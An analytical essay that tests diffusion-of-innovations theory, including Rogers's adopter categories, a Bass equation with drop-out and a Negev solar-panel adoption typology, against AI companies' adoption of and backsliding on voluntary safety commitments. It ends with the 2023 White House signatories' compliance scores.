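# Do adoption curves predict stalling and backsliding in AI developers' voluntary safety practices?

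## What diffusion theory says about uptake, stalling and abandonment

Diffusion of innovations is a theory of how new ideas and practices spread through a population. Everett Rogers, a communication scholar, gave it its standard form in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. Many early studies followed farmers deciding whether to plant hybrid corn or try a new weed spray. Later studies looked at new drugs among doctors, contraception in villages and teaching methods in schools. By the book's third edition, Rogers (1983) counted 3,085 publications in the field. The field's best-known finding is the S-curve, in which the cumulative number of adopters grows slowly at first, then fast, then levels off.

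Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI models have adopted several voluntary safety practices, and some have later weakened or dropped them. Signed commitments are public pledges to handle AI risks in stated ways, often made jointly and at a government's request. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. A pause promise is a commitment in such a framework to halt development or release if safeguards fall short. Model testing means examining each new model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. A safety report, often called a system card or model card, is the document on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with the model.

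Rogers's definition of an innovation covers voluntary safety practices because it includes any idea, practice or object that is new to the potential adopter, however old it is elsewhere. The adopter can be an organisation or a person. Adoption means deciding to make full use of the innovation, so a company that signs a pledge and changes nothing has not adopted the practice. Rogers also warned that innovations consisting mostly of information, such as a management method, are hard to study because outsiders cannot easily observe whether anyone uses them.

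### From first knowledge to routine

Rogers divides the adoption decision into five stages: knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. A developer adopting a safety framework might first learn that other companies publish such documents, then form a view of whether one would be worth having, commit to writing one, and carry out the tests it describes. The confirmation stage is open-ended. During it, the adopter looks for reassurance that the choice was right and may reverse it if the news is bad.

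Rogers thought implementation problems were more serious in organisations because the people who decide are often not the people who implement. Group pressure can also change the order of the stages, so that people decide before they are persuaded. In a Korean village that he studied, a government official lectured a meeting of married women about the intrauterine device and then called for a show of hands. Eighteen women volunteered and went straight to a nearby clinic. Something similar may happen when a government invites a group of companies to sign the same pledge.

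Adopters also alter what they adopt, which Rogers calls re-invention. He admitted that he missed it completely in 1954, when an Iowa farmer described the peculiar ways he used a weed spray and Rogers simply ticked "adopter" on his form. Later researchers who looked for re-invention found a good deal of it. In a national survey of American schools that had adopted new educational programmes, 56 percent had implemented only selected parts, and 20 percent of the adoptions involved large changes. A study of a staffing reform in four schools concluded that the reform was "little more than a word for most participants". This is close to what other writers call symbolic adoption, which means taking up a practice in name while changing little in conduct.

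Re-invention is not necessarily a bad sign, since schools that adapted a programme to their own circumstances were less likely to drop it later. An AI developer that rewrites its safety framework may be fitting the practice to its situation or backing out of it, and the rewriting alone does not show which. Rogers expected more re-invention when the parts of an innovation are easy to separate. This is especially true of a written policy, because a company can delete one promise and keep the rest of the document.

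### The five adopter categories

Rogers sorts adopters into groups by when they adopted. He treats the adoption dates as a bell curve and divides it at whole standard deviations from the average date (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread around an average).

| Category | Share of adopters | Time of adoption | Rogers's one-word character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | more than two standard deviations before the average | venturesome |
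| Early adopters | 13.5% | between two and one before | respectable |
| Early majority | 34% | within one before | deliberate |
| Late majority | 34% | within one after | skeptical |
| Laggards | 16% | more than one after | traditional |

Any bell curve cut at those points gives the same percentages, so they are a product of the method rather than a finding about people. Rogers did claim to have found that the groups differ in character. Innovators have enough money to absorb a failure and contacts well outside their local circle. Early adopters are respected people whom others consult before deciding. The early majority adopt after some deliberation. The late majority wait until most others have adopted, then do so under peer pressure. Laggards have few resources and judge by past practice. In general, earlier adopters are richer and better educated, and run larger operations.

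The scheme is hard to apply to a handful of AI companies. Among twenty companies, 2.5 percent is half a company, so the categories can serve only as rough labels. The scheme also assumes that everyone eventually adopts. If half the population has not, nobody can tell from the dates alone whether the most recent adopters are the early majority of a process still under way or the laggards of one that has stopped. Finally, the categories record a single date per adopter, whereas the eight adoption paths in a typology built for solar panels follow a trajectory.

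Rogers conceded that "laggard" is a bad name that reflects his field's bias towards thinking innovations are good. In 1954 he interviewed a farmer who had refused all the new agricultural chemicals because, he said, they killed the earthworms and songbirds in his fields. Rogers thought this irrational and scored him as a laggard. By 1983, after American regulators had banned several of those chemicals, Rogers regarded him as a "superinnovator" in organic farming. Similarly, a company that declines a safety practice has the same place in the order of adoption whether it is neglecting safety or has judged the practice to be a poor one.

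Rogers places the S-curve's takeoff between 10 and 25 percent adoption, when potential adopters begin to hear about the practice from peers who use it. After that, he wrote, the spread is probably impossible to stop. Research on tipping points puts the critical mass at a similar level. Some of this research descends from threshold models, in which each member acts once enough of its peers have. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) puts the critical mass typically at about 20 to 30 percent of the population.

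### Dropping a practice after adopting it

Rogers calls dropping a practice after adopting it "discontinuance". He distinguishes replacement, where adopters switch to something better (as from slide rules to pocket calculators), from disenchantment, where the practice disappoints them. Discontinuance can also be forced by a regulator, as when the US Environmental Protection Agency banned the insecticide DDT in 1972. Backsliding is a broader term that means weakening, breaking or withdrawing a practice after adopting it, so a company can backslide without dropping the practice entirely.

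Discontinuance is common enough to affect the adoption curve. The rural sociologist Leuthold concluded in 1967, from a statewide sample of Wisconsin farmers, that about as many farmers dropped an innovation in any given year as adopted it for the first time. At those rates, counting only new adopters would suggest that a practice is growing when its number of users is steady.

Rogers generalised, mostly from evidence on farms, that later adopters are more likely than earlier ones to discontinue an innovation. Among Ohio farmers, 14 percent of the innovators and early adopters had discontinued, against 27 percent of the early majority, 34 percent of the late majority and 40 percent of the laggards. A study of Canadian farmers found 18, 24, 26 and 37 percent for the same groups. Rogers's explanation was that later adopters had less schooling and were more likely to misuse an innovation that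 could have worked for them, and that they had less money to keep it going. He concluded that discontinuers share the characteristics of laggards.

Later research gives that conclusion less support. Vrain, Wilson and Andrews (2022), in *The discontinuance of low carbon digital products and services*, review evidence on both sides and note that York and Turcotte found no significant link between low education or low income and giving up Facebook. Ng (2018), in *Building an Innovation Discontinuance Model*, cites a study by Cho of company intranets, in which the people who stopped using the system were no less innovative than those who continued.

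Vrain and colleagues also surveyed 995 British consumers in 2019 and again in 2020 about sixteen products and services, including car clubs, smart heating and apps for buying food that would otherwise go to waste. They compared 168 people who had stopped using an item between the two rounds with 182 who had continued and 623 who had not adopted at either date. The people who had stopped resembled innovators in that they were younger, better off, more open to change and more active online than the non-adopters. Their digital skills were higher even than those of the people who continued, so a lack of skill does not explain why they stopped. They scored below the continuing adopters only on how much they had taken up, and on that measure they were still far above the non-adopters.

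All sixteen items were near the start of their adoption curves, so everyone who had adopted them, including those who later left, was an early adopter. The survey therefore shows that early adopters do leave and that discontinuers need not resemble laggards. It can't test Rogers's claim that late adopters leave at a higher rate, because there were no late adopters yet. The farm studies did compare early and late adopters, and they support his claim, though even in Ohio one in seven of the earliest adopters gave up.

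Early and late adopters may also leave for different reasons. Ng cites work on online services by Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee, who found that early adopters tend to leave because they have found something better, and late adopters because they are disenchanted. The British discontinuers fit this pattern poorly, because they were early adopters who seem to have become disenchanted. Between the two rounds, their ratings of an item's advantage, convenience and practical fit all fell, while the ratings of continuing adopters barely changed.

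The survey also found that services were 2.24 times as likely to be dropped as products. Vrain and colleagues connect this with sunk costs, since the owner of an electric car wants to get some use out of the money already spent, while a subscriber can simply stop. A published promise is more like the subscription. People who had stopped using a product or service also reported a drop in favourable word of mouth, and fewer of them knew another adopter. The direction of causation is unclear, since people who have lost interest in something may also stop hearing about it. Ng reports a line of research that takes the opposite view, that leaving is a private decision because adopters have first-hand experience by then and no longer need the opinion of others. The difference would matter a good deal among AI developers, who watch one another closely, because if leaving is social, each withdrawal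 makes the next more likely.

Ng also distinguishes people who take a break from those who leave for good. In her study of Twitter, which combined data on 28,404 accounts with a survey of 419 users, breaks usually resulted from information overload, while permanent departures had more to do with perceived shortcomings of the service or a move to another. Whether leavers can return matters in mathematical models of decline.

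### Practices whose benefit is an event that does not happen

AI safety practices are preventive innovations, which people adopt to avoid an unwanted future event and which Rogers singled out as slow to spread. His examples are seat belts, insurance, contraceptives and earthquake preparations, and a book chapter, *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010), adds burglar alarms, flood insurance and low-salt diets. Many innovations offer more of something desirable, and soon. A farmer who plants better seed, for example, sees the difference at harvest. The reward for a preventive innovation comes later, and Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, attributed their slow spread partly to that delay. The reward is also uncertain because the unwanted event might never have happened anyway, so a driver who gets home safely doesn't learn whether the seat belt works.

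This weakens nearly everything that makes an innovation spread. Rogers lists five qualities that speed adoption: a perceived advantage over what came before, a fit with the adopter's values and needs, simplicity, the chance to try the innovation on a small scale, and results that other people can see. Neighbours see no results when a disaster does not occur, and a small trial of an earthquake kit is uninformative without an earthquake.

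People often approve of a preventive practice without adopting it. Rogers cites surveys in countries such as India and Pakistan in which 80 percent or more of parents knew about family planning and favoured it, but only 15 or 20 percent practised it. He also blamed poor access and side effects, so the preventive nature of contraception does not fully explain the difference. Sometimes an event, known as a cue to action, turns a favourable attitude into conduct. Many women took up contraception after a pregnancy scare. For an AI developer, the equivalent would presumably be a serious accident or near miss, its own or a competitor's.

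Drivers who wear seat belts mainly protect themselves, whereas a developer that tests whether its model can help people build weapons mainly protects others. The developer also bears the expense and delay of testing, which its competitors may avoid. In Rogers's theory, adoption depends mostly on the advantage adopters see for themselves, so a practice that mainly benefits outsiders should spread even more slowly than seat belts did, unless governments, customers or staff find a way to reward it.

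Rogers expected innovations with little perceived advantage to be adopted slowly and discontinued quickly. Several of the farm studies supported the more general rule that innovations that spread quickly lose few of their adopters.

### The Bass equation, with and without drop-out

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass wrote the S-curve as an equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (p + qx)(1 - x)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

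- $x$ is the share of the population that has adopted, from 0 to 1, and $t$ is time in years.
- $dx/dt$ is the speed at which that share is growing at a given moment.
- $p$ measures outside influence: the yearly rate at which non-adopters take up the practice because of advertising, news or official pressure, whatever their peers are doing.
- $q$ measures imitation. It is multiplied by $x$, so the pull on non-adopters grows with the number of adopters around them.
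- $1 - x$ is the share that has not adopted and still could.

At the start $x$ is zero, so imitation contributes nothing and adoption grows at rate $p$. As adopters accumulate, $qx$ becomes the larger term and growth accelerates. Later the shrinking share of non-adopters, $1 - x$, slows growth.

Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting information from S-curves of language change*, used the equation (with other letters) to study how a curve's shape relates to its cause. Without imitation, the curve is steepest on the first day and flattens from then on. They found this shape in the German spelling reform of 1996, an official decision to replace "ß" with "ss" after short vowels, for which the fitted value for imitation was zero. The spelling of Russian surnames in English, which no such authority had laid down, followed an S-curve, with a fitted value of zero for outside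 influence. They also derived the fraction of all adoptions due to outside influence, $(p/q)\ln[(p+q)/p]$, which is about a fifth when $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.4$. If companies took up a practice because a government asked them to, its adoption curve should therefore look more like that of the spelling reform, and the lack of a slow start would be a clue that the pressure came from outside.

The Bass equation rests on an assumption that Ghanbarnejad and colleagues state openly: nobody who has adopted ever goes back. Under that assumption adoption always ends at 100 percent. To allow for discontinuance, let a constant fraction $d$ of current adopters drop the practice each year:

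$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (p + qx)(1 - x) - dx$$

In the last term $dx$ means $d$ times $x$. The ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens out, is the value of $x$ at which take-up and drop-out cancel. Setting the right-hand side to zero and multiplying out gives $qx^2 - (q - p - d)x - p = 0$, whose positive solution is

$$x^* = \frac{(q - p - d) + \sqrt{(q - p - d)^2 + 4pq}}{2q}$$

If $p = 0.03$, $q = 0.4$ and one adopter in ten leaves each year ($d = 0.1$), uptake levels off at $(0.27 + \sqrt{0.1209})/0.8$, or about 77 percent.

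| Years since the start | Share adopting, no drop-out | Share adopting, 10% of adopters leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 27% |
| 10 | 84% | 60% |
| 15 | 98% | 74% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 77% |

At the ceiling, about 7.7 percent of the population takes up the practice each year and another 7.7 percent gives it up, much as Leuthold found on Wisconsin farms, although some of the people the equation counts as new adopters are former adopters returning. Total adoption therefore stagnates while part of the population has still not adopted the practice. A preventive practice would stagnate at a lower level because imitation is weak and the rate of disenchantment is high.

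Drop-out alone does not make the curve turn down. At $x = 0$ the speed of growth is $p$, which is positive. It stays positive at every level below the ceiling $x^*$, because the expression for it is a downward-opening parabola in $x$ with no other root between zero and $x^*$. At $x^*$ the speed is zero, so the curve cannot pass through the ceiling. A curve that starts from zero therefore keeps rising towards $x^*$, but it can stall because growth slows towards zero as it gets close.

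Adoption falls only if the ceiling drops below the level already reached, which requires a change in $p$, $q$ or $d$. If the practice has settled at 77 percent and the yearly drop-out rate rises from 10 to 30 percent, the ceiling drops to 37.5 percent and adoption declines towards it. If imitation weakens instead, with $q$ going from 0.4 to 0.1, the ceiling drops to about 42 percent. The equation does not include the causes of such changes, which could be a change of government, a rival's withdrawal, or a rise in what the practice costs.

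This result assumes that those who leave can adopt again. If every departure were permanent, the pool of possible adopters would eventually run out. With the same three numbers, adoption would then peak at a little under half the population around the eleventh year and decline towards zero, without any change from outside. The first assumption seems to fit companies better, because a developer that withdraws a policy can restore it and will probably hear from people who want it to. The equation also assumes a large population, in which chance averages out. Among a dozen companies, two departures in one year could be chance, and only a sustained fall, or several companies leaving for the same reason, would point to a change in conditions.

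### Four predictions about AI developers

Applied to the voluntary safety practices of AI developers, the theory yields four predictions.

1. **Uptake is S-shaped.** A practice begins with one or two companies, spreads faster as others copy them, and then slows. If most adopters arrive on the same day, outside pressure is the likelier explanation, and imitation between peers had little to do with it.

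2. **Uptake slows near a ceiling.** New adopters become rarer as the supply of willing companies runs down, and the ceiling may lie well short of the whole industry. This is easy to confirm by accident, because any count of a small population must stop growing sometime. The more telling observation is whether growth fades gradually, as the equation requires, or breaks off while many companies that could adopt have yet to do so.

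3. **A late cluster adopts less deeply.** Rogers's late majority come in because their peers expect it of them, and an adopter who is responding to expectations has reason to do as much as is visible and little more. The prediction is an inference from his portrait of the group, and it needs a measure of depth, such as how specific a company's framework is or whether it carries out the tests it describes.

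4. **Abandonment is concentrated among late adopters.** The farm studies support this one and the British survey casts doubt on it. A fair test has to compare rates, since there may be few late adopters to begin with, and it has to allow for time, since a company that adopted in the first year has had longer in which to change its mind. Of the four, it has the weakest support in the research on discontinuance, and it is also the one that would be most useful to anybody trying to guess which company will withdraw a promise next.

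## Solar panels in the Negev: eight adoption paths

Under Rogers's five categories, an early adopter who gives up a practice after three years is still an early adopter. *Beyond Leaders and Laggards* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and colleagues, 2025) argues that these categories leave out adopters who slow down, stall or decline. It makes the same objection to S-curve models such as the Bass equation. Its counterexample is solar power in Germany and Britain, where policy changes and public arguments about cost slowed adoption after it passed its supposed tipping point.

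The objection is right about Rogers's categories but slightly unfair to Rogers, who wrote at length about discontinuance but never built it into his classification. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues replace the single adoption date with eight adoption paths, each describing an adopter's whole trajectory compared with the average of its region.

### Counting panels from the air

About 100,000 Bedouin, members of an Arab minority in Israel, live in 1,192 scattered clusters of houses in the Negev desert. The state does not recognise these clusters as legal, and the national electricity grid does not reach them. Until the early 2010s the residents relied on diesel generators. *Practical challenges of photovoltaic systems in the rural Bedouin villages* (Kattan, Halasah and Abu Hamed, 2018), which draws on interviews in four villages, reports that solar panels became affordable around 2012 and households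 began to buy and install their own. They did so without official approval. Israeli law bars panels from the roofs of buildings that lack planning permission, according to The Times of Israel's *Pioneering Bedouin school models sustainable, solar-powered living*, and unrecognised villages cannot get permission.

No register of the panels exists, so Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues used aerial photographs from 2012, 2015, 2017, 2020, 2021 and 2022. Annotators traced every panel they could see, with an estimated F1 score of 0.885 (missed panels and false alarms both lower the score, and 1 is perfect). The researchers then divided each cluster's panel area by its built-up area, because there were no population figures to use instead. They call the result adoption intensity and measure it in square metres of panel per square kilometre of buildings.

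This is unusually good evidence about adoption because it covers the whole population and records what people did, whereas most research on off-grid solar power relies on surveys of what a sample of people say. However, the photographs record possession but not use, because a broken panel looks much like a working one from the air. Intensity also rises both when new households buy panels and when existing owners add more, so it doesn't separate how many households have panels from how many panels each one has.

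### Four features and one index

The classification uses four features of each cluster, including entry time, latest intensity and latest trajectory. Entry time is the date the cluster first reaches 20 percent of the regional mean intensity. The authors tried thresholds from 10 to 60 percent and chose 20 because it gave the widest spread of dates and the distribution closest to a bell curve, and because about 92 percent of clusters reached it. Latest intensity is the cluster's level in 2022 as a percentage of that year's regional mean. Latest trajectory is the direction in which the cluster last crossed the regional mean. It is "uphill" if the cluster rose above the mean, "downhill" if it fell below, and "stable" if it never crossed.

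The fourth feature, the adoption over time index, is the authors' own invention. To compute it they fit a smooth curve to each cluster's six measurements and another to the regional means. They take the area under the cluster's curve, divide it by the area under the regional curve and multiply by 100, which gives a score $\tilde{A}$. A cluster with $\tilde{A} = 100$ has had as much solar panel, added up over the decade, as the average cluster. They then adjust the score for time spent on the "wrong" side of the mean:

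$$\text{ATI} = \tilde{A} - f\,(\tilde{A} - 100)$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the period that the cluster spent on the opposite side of the mean from its overall standing. The adjustment penalizes a cluster with $\tilde{A}$ above 100 for its years below the mean and rewards a cluster with $\tilde{A}$ below 100 for its years above the mean.

The formula for $f$ needs a switch that picks out the right intervals. Suppose the curves cross $n$ times, at dates $t_1$ to $t_n$, in a period running from $t_0$ to $t_{n+1}$. At crossing $j$, let $\alpha_j$ be the angle between the two curves, positive if the cluster is rising above the mean and negative if it is falling below. Then

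$$S_j = \frac{1 - \operatorname{sgn}(\sin\alpha_j)\,\operatorname{sgn}(\tilde{A} - 100)}{2}$$

$$f = \frac{(t_1 - t_0)(1 - S_1) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}(t_{j+1} - t_j)\,S_j}{t_{n+1} - t_0}$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. $S_j$ equals 1 when a crossing takes the cluster to the side that doesn't match its overall score, and 0 otherwise. A cluster that never crosses the mean has no adjustment.

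An invented village had 80 units of adoption intensity in 2012 and has neither added nor removed a panel since. The regional mean rises linearly from 0 in 2012 to 100 in 2022. The area under the village's curve is 80 × 10 = 800 and the area under the mean is 500, so $\tilde{A}$ is 160. The mean overtakes the village after eight years. Because the village then falls below the mean while its overall score is above 100, $S_1 = 1$. The first eight years add nothing to $f$ and the last two count in full, so $f = 2/10 = 0.2$. The penalty is 0.2 × 60 = 12, and the index is 148.

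The index would also be 148 for a village with the same total area that spent its *first* two years below the mean and the other eight above it. It measures how much and how steadily a village adopted, but not the order of events. In the Negev data, the average index hardly differed between clusters that had sped up and clusters that had slowed down, so telling them apart required the latest trajectory and latest intensity.

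The adjustment only moves scores towards 100, and it reduced the standard deviation from 85 to 77, so strictly the index cannot increase dispersion at the extremes, although they say it does. Extreme clusters stand out more because the clusters that cross the mean have moved closer to the middle.

A more practical worry is that the curve-fitting could produce crossings that never happened. For each cluster, the authors choose the candidate curve with the highest $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. The candidates include the usual S-curves, a straight line and polynomials up to the fifth degree. A fifth-degree polynomial can pass exactly through any six points, so the rule, taken literally, would select it nearly every time, even if it swung wildly in the years without a photograph and created a false crossing there. The effect is probably limited, because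 57.6 percent of clusters had no crossing.

### The rules for the eight paths

The authors then grade each cluster on each measure. A cluster within 0.44 standard deviations of the mean is medium, and one outside that band is high or low (or, for entry time, early or late). On a bell curve the band holds 34 percent of cases, which the authors equate with half of Rogers's early majority plus half of his late majority. Calculated from the means and standard deviations they report, the cut-offs are about 63 and 131 for the index, about 61 and 139 for latest intensity, and roughly April 2014 and June 2016 for entry time.

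| Adoption path | Index | Entry time | Latest trajectory | Latest intensity | Share of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | high | early | stable | high | 13% |
| Accelerating | high | early | uphill | high | 8% |
| Decelerating | high | early | downhill | medium or low | 5% |
| Leaping | low or medium | late | uphill | high | 2% |
| Moderate | medium | early or middle | stable or uphill | medium | 19% |
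| Declining moderate | medium | early or middle | downhill | low | 13% |
| Lagging | low | any | stable or downhill | low | 37% |
| Non-adopting | zero | none | none | zero | 3% |

Leading clusters start well above the mean and stay there. Accelerating clusters start slightly later, rise above the mean early on, and stay high. The authors think accelerating clusters could be better models for others to copy than leading ones, because pioneers are often enthusiasts whom cautious neighbours do not identify with. Decelerating clusters also start strongly, but then slow or stall and finish below the mean. Leaping clusters start late and climb steeply to a high level. Moderate clusters stay near the mean, while declining moderate clusters stay near it for some years and then fall behind. Lagging clusters have some panels but never many, and non-adopting clusters have none.

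The invented village has a high index, early entry, a downhill trajectory and a latest intensity of 80, which is medium. It is therefore decelerating, although it has not lost any panels.

These rules are incomplete. The grades allow 144 combinations, and Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues discarded 45 as impossible. The rows above cover 18 of the remaining 99, plus the non-adopters. No row fits, for example, a cluster that entered late and ended up near the mean with a medium index. The researchers describe the table as a general scheme, and they must have used fuller rules, since they gave every cluster a label. Anyone applying the typology elsewhere would have to fill the gaps by judgement.

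### A fifth of the clusters in retreat

The authors present two of the eight paths as new, the decelerating and declining moderate paths, which together account for 18 percent of clusters. The study's main empirical claim is that losing ground after a good start is common. Nearly a third of the clusters that had once done well enough to leave the lagging group ended on one of these two paths.

"Retreat" here means a downhill trajectory, which shows only that a cluster grew more slowly than the region after the last crossing. The label does not distinguish between removing panels (the equivalent of backsliding on a safety practice), buying none (a stall) and buying fewer than neighbouring clusters did (a slowdown). The typical case seems to have been a stall, since the median curve for declining moderate clusters was slightly above the regional mean until 2018 and then flattened. The authors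 suggest worn-out components and poor maintenance as causes, citing studies from Bangladesh, China and Côte d'Ivoire, but they did not investigate causes in the Negev.

Only 2 percent of clusters leaped, meaning that they started late and then overtook earlier adopters. Late entrants had cheaper panels, more suppliers and their neighbours' experience to draw on, and some research on whole countries suggests that such advantages let latecomers overtake. The rarity of leaping is consistent with the prediction that late clusters adopt less deeply, though a village that entered in 2018 had only four years to overtake anyone.

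The study cannot test the prediction that abandonment is concentrated among late adopters, because its classification rules exclude late adopters from both of the paths named for retreat. A decelerating cluster must have entered early, and a declining moderate one early or in the middle. A late entrant that slips back usually has a low index and is classified as lagging. About a tenth of lagging clusters, roughly 44, had a downhill trajectory, and they made up about one in six of all clusters with such a trajectory. A count of only the two named retreating paths would include no late adopters and could wrongly suggest that late adopters do not retreat.

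To see how clusters moved between paths, the authors split the decade at 2017 and classified each half separately, keeping the original entry times. They ranked the paths, from lowest to highest, as non-adopting, lagging, declining moderate, moderate, decelerating, leaping, accelerating and leading. Between the two halves, 66.4 percent of clusters stayed on the same path, 16.7 percent moved up and 16.9 percent moved down.

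Lagging clusters were the least likely to leave their path, and 384 of 441 stayed there. The most common move up was from lagging to moderate, made by 7.4 percent of all clusters, and the most common move down was from declining moderate to lagging, made by 58 clusters. About 130 leading clusters kept their position, while 36 dropped to declining moderate and about 20 to moderate.

The authors observe that falls were more abrupt than climbs, with about 35 clusters dropping five tiers or more. This is essentially the group that went from leading to declining moderate. These clusters did fall, but the number of tiers means little because it depends on how the authors ranked the paths. The drop counts as five tiers because they placed decelerating and leaping, two paths with little in common, between moderate and accelerating.

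### Labelling a path and forecasting one

Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues describe the latest trajectory as a proxy for future progress and suggest the method could identify deceleration early. They did not test either idea. A label such as "decelerating" summarises a slowdown that has already happened, and the method does not project a curve beyond the last photograph.

The paper's comparison of the two halves is the closest thing to a test. A guess in 2017 that every cluster would stay on its path would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Even that overstates what an observer could have known in 2017, because both halves seem to come from a single curve fitted to all six photographs, so the "2017" label already contains information from 2022. Much of the success also comes from lagging clusters that kept lagging. Leaders about to drop would be the most useful cases to predict,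 but until they drop they are on the same path as the leaders that stay.

The median curves were bound to resemble the eight idealised shapes, because the authors sorted the clusters by the features that define those shapes. The close match therefore doesn't support the framework either, although the authors offer it as support. Statistical methods that derive the groups from the data also have problems. In *Does group-based trajectory modeling estimate spurious trajectories?*, Mésidor, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) used simulated data to show that one popular method from health research can generate spurious findings.

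A forecasting method should be tested on data that was not used to fit it. Zielonka, Wen and Trutnevyte (2023), in *Probabilistic projections of granular energy technology diffusion at subnational level*, did this for solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars in 2,148 Swiss municipalities. They fitted twelve kinds of S-curve to the earlier years of the record and compared the projections with the later years, a procedure called hindcasting. Single fitted curves tended to level off too low. Projections that pooled municipalities with similar histories and gave a range of outcomes were more accurate. The Bass equation was among the less accurate curves on average, though it did well in some places.

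Zielonka and Trutnevyte (2025), in *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, extended the work to 39 countries and 72 model variants. No variant was consistently best, and a combination weighted by past performance beat each variant alone. They warn that short records make projections less reliable and that a recent fall in growth can make a curve flatten too soon. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports the stricter view that no estimate of the final level is trustworthy before the curve has passed its midpoint. A curve fitted when uptake slows will therefore often put the final level too low.

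The typology is also hard to use for prediction because it measures villages against a changing regional mean, so a village's label depends as much on its neighbours' purchases as on its own. If the mean had risen only to 50 by 2022, the invented village with its constant 80 units would have stayed above it throughout and, with the same cut-offs, would have been a leading cluster.

A fall relative to the average can also accompany either weaker or stronger growth. *From Expansion to Consolidation* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely new panels appeared around older ones in 507 of the Negev communities, and over what distance. In the early years, communities where that distance shrank relative to the average also had weaker growth in adoption. By the last years of the record, adoption was growing faster in communities where the distance shrank than in those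 where it held steady. Someone who had learned in 2017 to read a relative decline in distance as a bad sign would have been wrong by 2022. This measure differs from the adoption paths, but the same lesson applies to them.

The method requires a continuous measure, because areas and crossings provide little information about a practice that an adopter either has or lacks. When a company publishes a safety framework, its curve goes from zero to one in a day and doesn't show what the company does next. A graded score of the company's conduct would be more comparable to panel area.

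The method also needs many entities, because it derives every benchmark from the mean and standard deviation. One cluster among 1,192 barely affects the mean, but one company among nine can change it a lot. If all nine score 50 and one then improves to 95, the mean rises to 55, leaving the eight unchanged companies 9 percent below average.

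## The White House commitments: three waves of signatories

In July 2023 seven companies signed voluntary commitments with President Joe Biden's administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. Researchers later scored all sixteen on how far they had kept the commitments, which makes it possible to compare how deeply early and late signatories adopted them.

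The companies made eight commitments:

1. Red-teaming: have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.
2. Information sharing: tell governments and other companies about the risks they find.
3. Model weight security: protect the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and would let a thief run it.
4. Third-party reporting: reward outsiders who report flaws.
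5. Watermarking and provenance: help people recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Public reporting: publish what each model can and cannot do and how it fared in safety tests.
7. Research on societal risks, including bias, privacy and harm to children.
8. Work on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company some way behind the leaders could have signed it without taking on any obligations. When the eight companies joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

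Fifteen of the sixteen companies signed within about two months, so the adoption curve lacks the slow start that the first of the four predictions calls for. It looks more like the curve for the German spelling reform, where the pressure came from an authority. The order of signing is also weak evidence of a company's attitude, because the September companies signed only two months after the first group, and the White House may have approached the best-known developers first, in which case the dates reflect the order of its invitations.

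### Thirty indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned one point for an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The researchers counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

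The scoring was fairly strict. Adobe red-teams its image generator, Firefly, but got no point for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Amazon reported that outsiders had attacked its models but left out the results, so it got no point for reporting on adversarial testing.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies earned about half the available points, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. For instance, it is hard to say how much a company must do to keep a promise of "protecting children".

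The average company scored 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83.3 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3 percent). The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 percent and the September 2023 signatories 44.6 percent. The two groups' scores barely overlap. Every July signatory except Inflection scored at least 66.7 percent, while the highest-scoring September signatory, IBM, scored 53.3 percent.

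The averages for all sixteen companies in the table below come from the study, and the averages for the two groups are calculated from its scores for each company.

| Commitment | All sixteen | July 2023 signatories | September 2023 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Societal risk research | 55% | 71% | 41% |
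| Information sharing | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| Third-party reporting | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Model weight security | 23% | 38% | 13% |

Watermarking scored high partly because the researchers gave full marks by default to companies, such as Anthropic, that made no models that produce sound or images. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84 percent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

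Model weight security had the lowest average score, although the paper reports it as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent. The averages differ because Palantir has all three points in the score tables but is listed in the text among eleven companies with none. If the text is right, the September signatories scored zero on this commitment and their overall average falls from 44.6 to 43.3 percent, which hardly affects the comparison. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points.

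Scores on some individual promises were even lower. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### Whether lateness explains the gap

At face value, the scores support the prediction that late adopters adopt less deeply. What the companies reported publicly also fits Rogers's description of people who adopt because others expect it. All eight September signatories described what their models could do and listed forbidden uses, which a company might well do for commercial reasons. None of them published safety evaluations, whereas five of the seven July signatories did.

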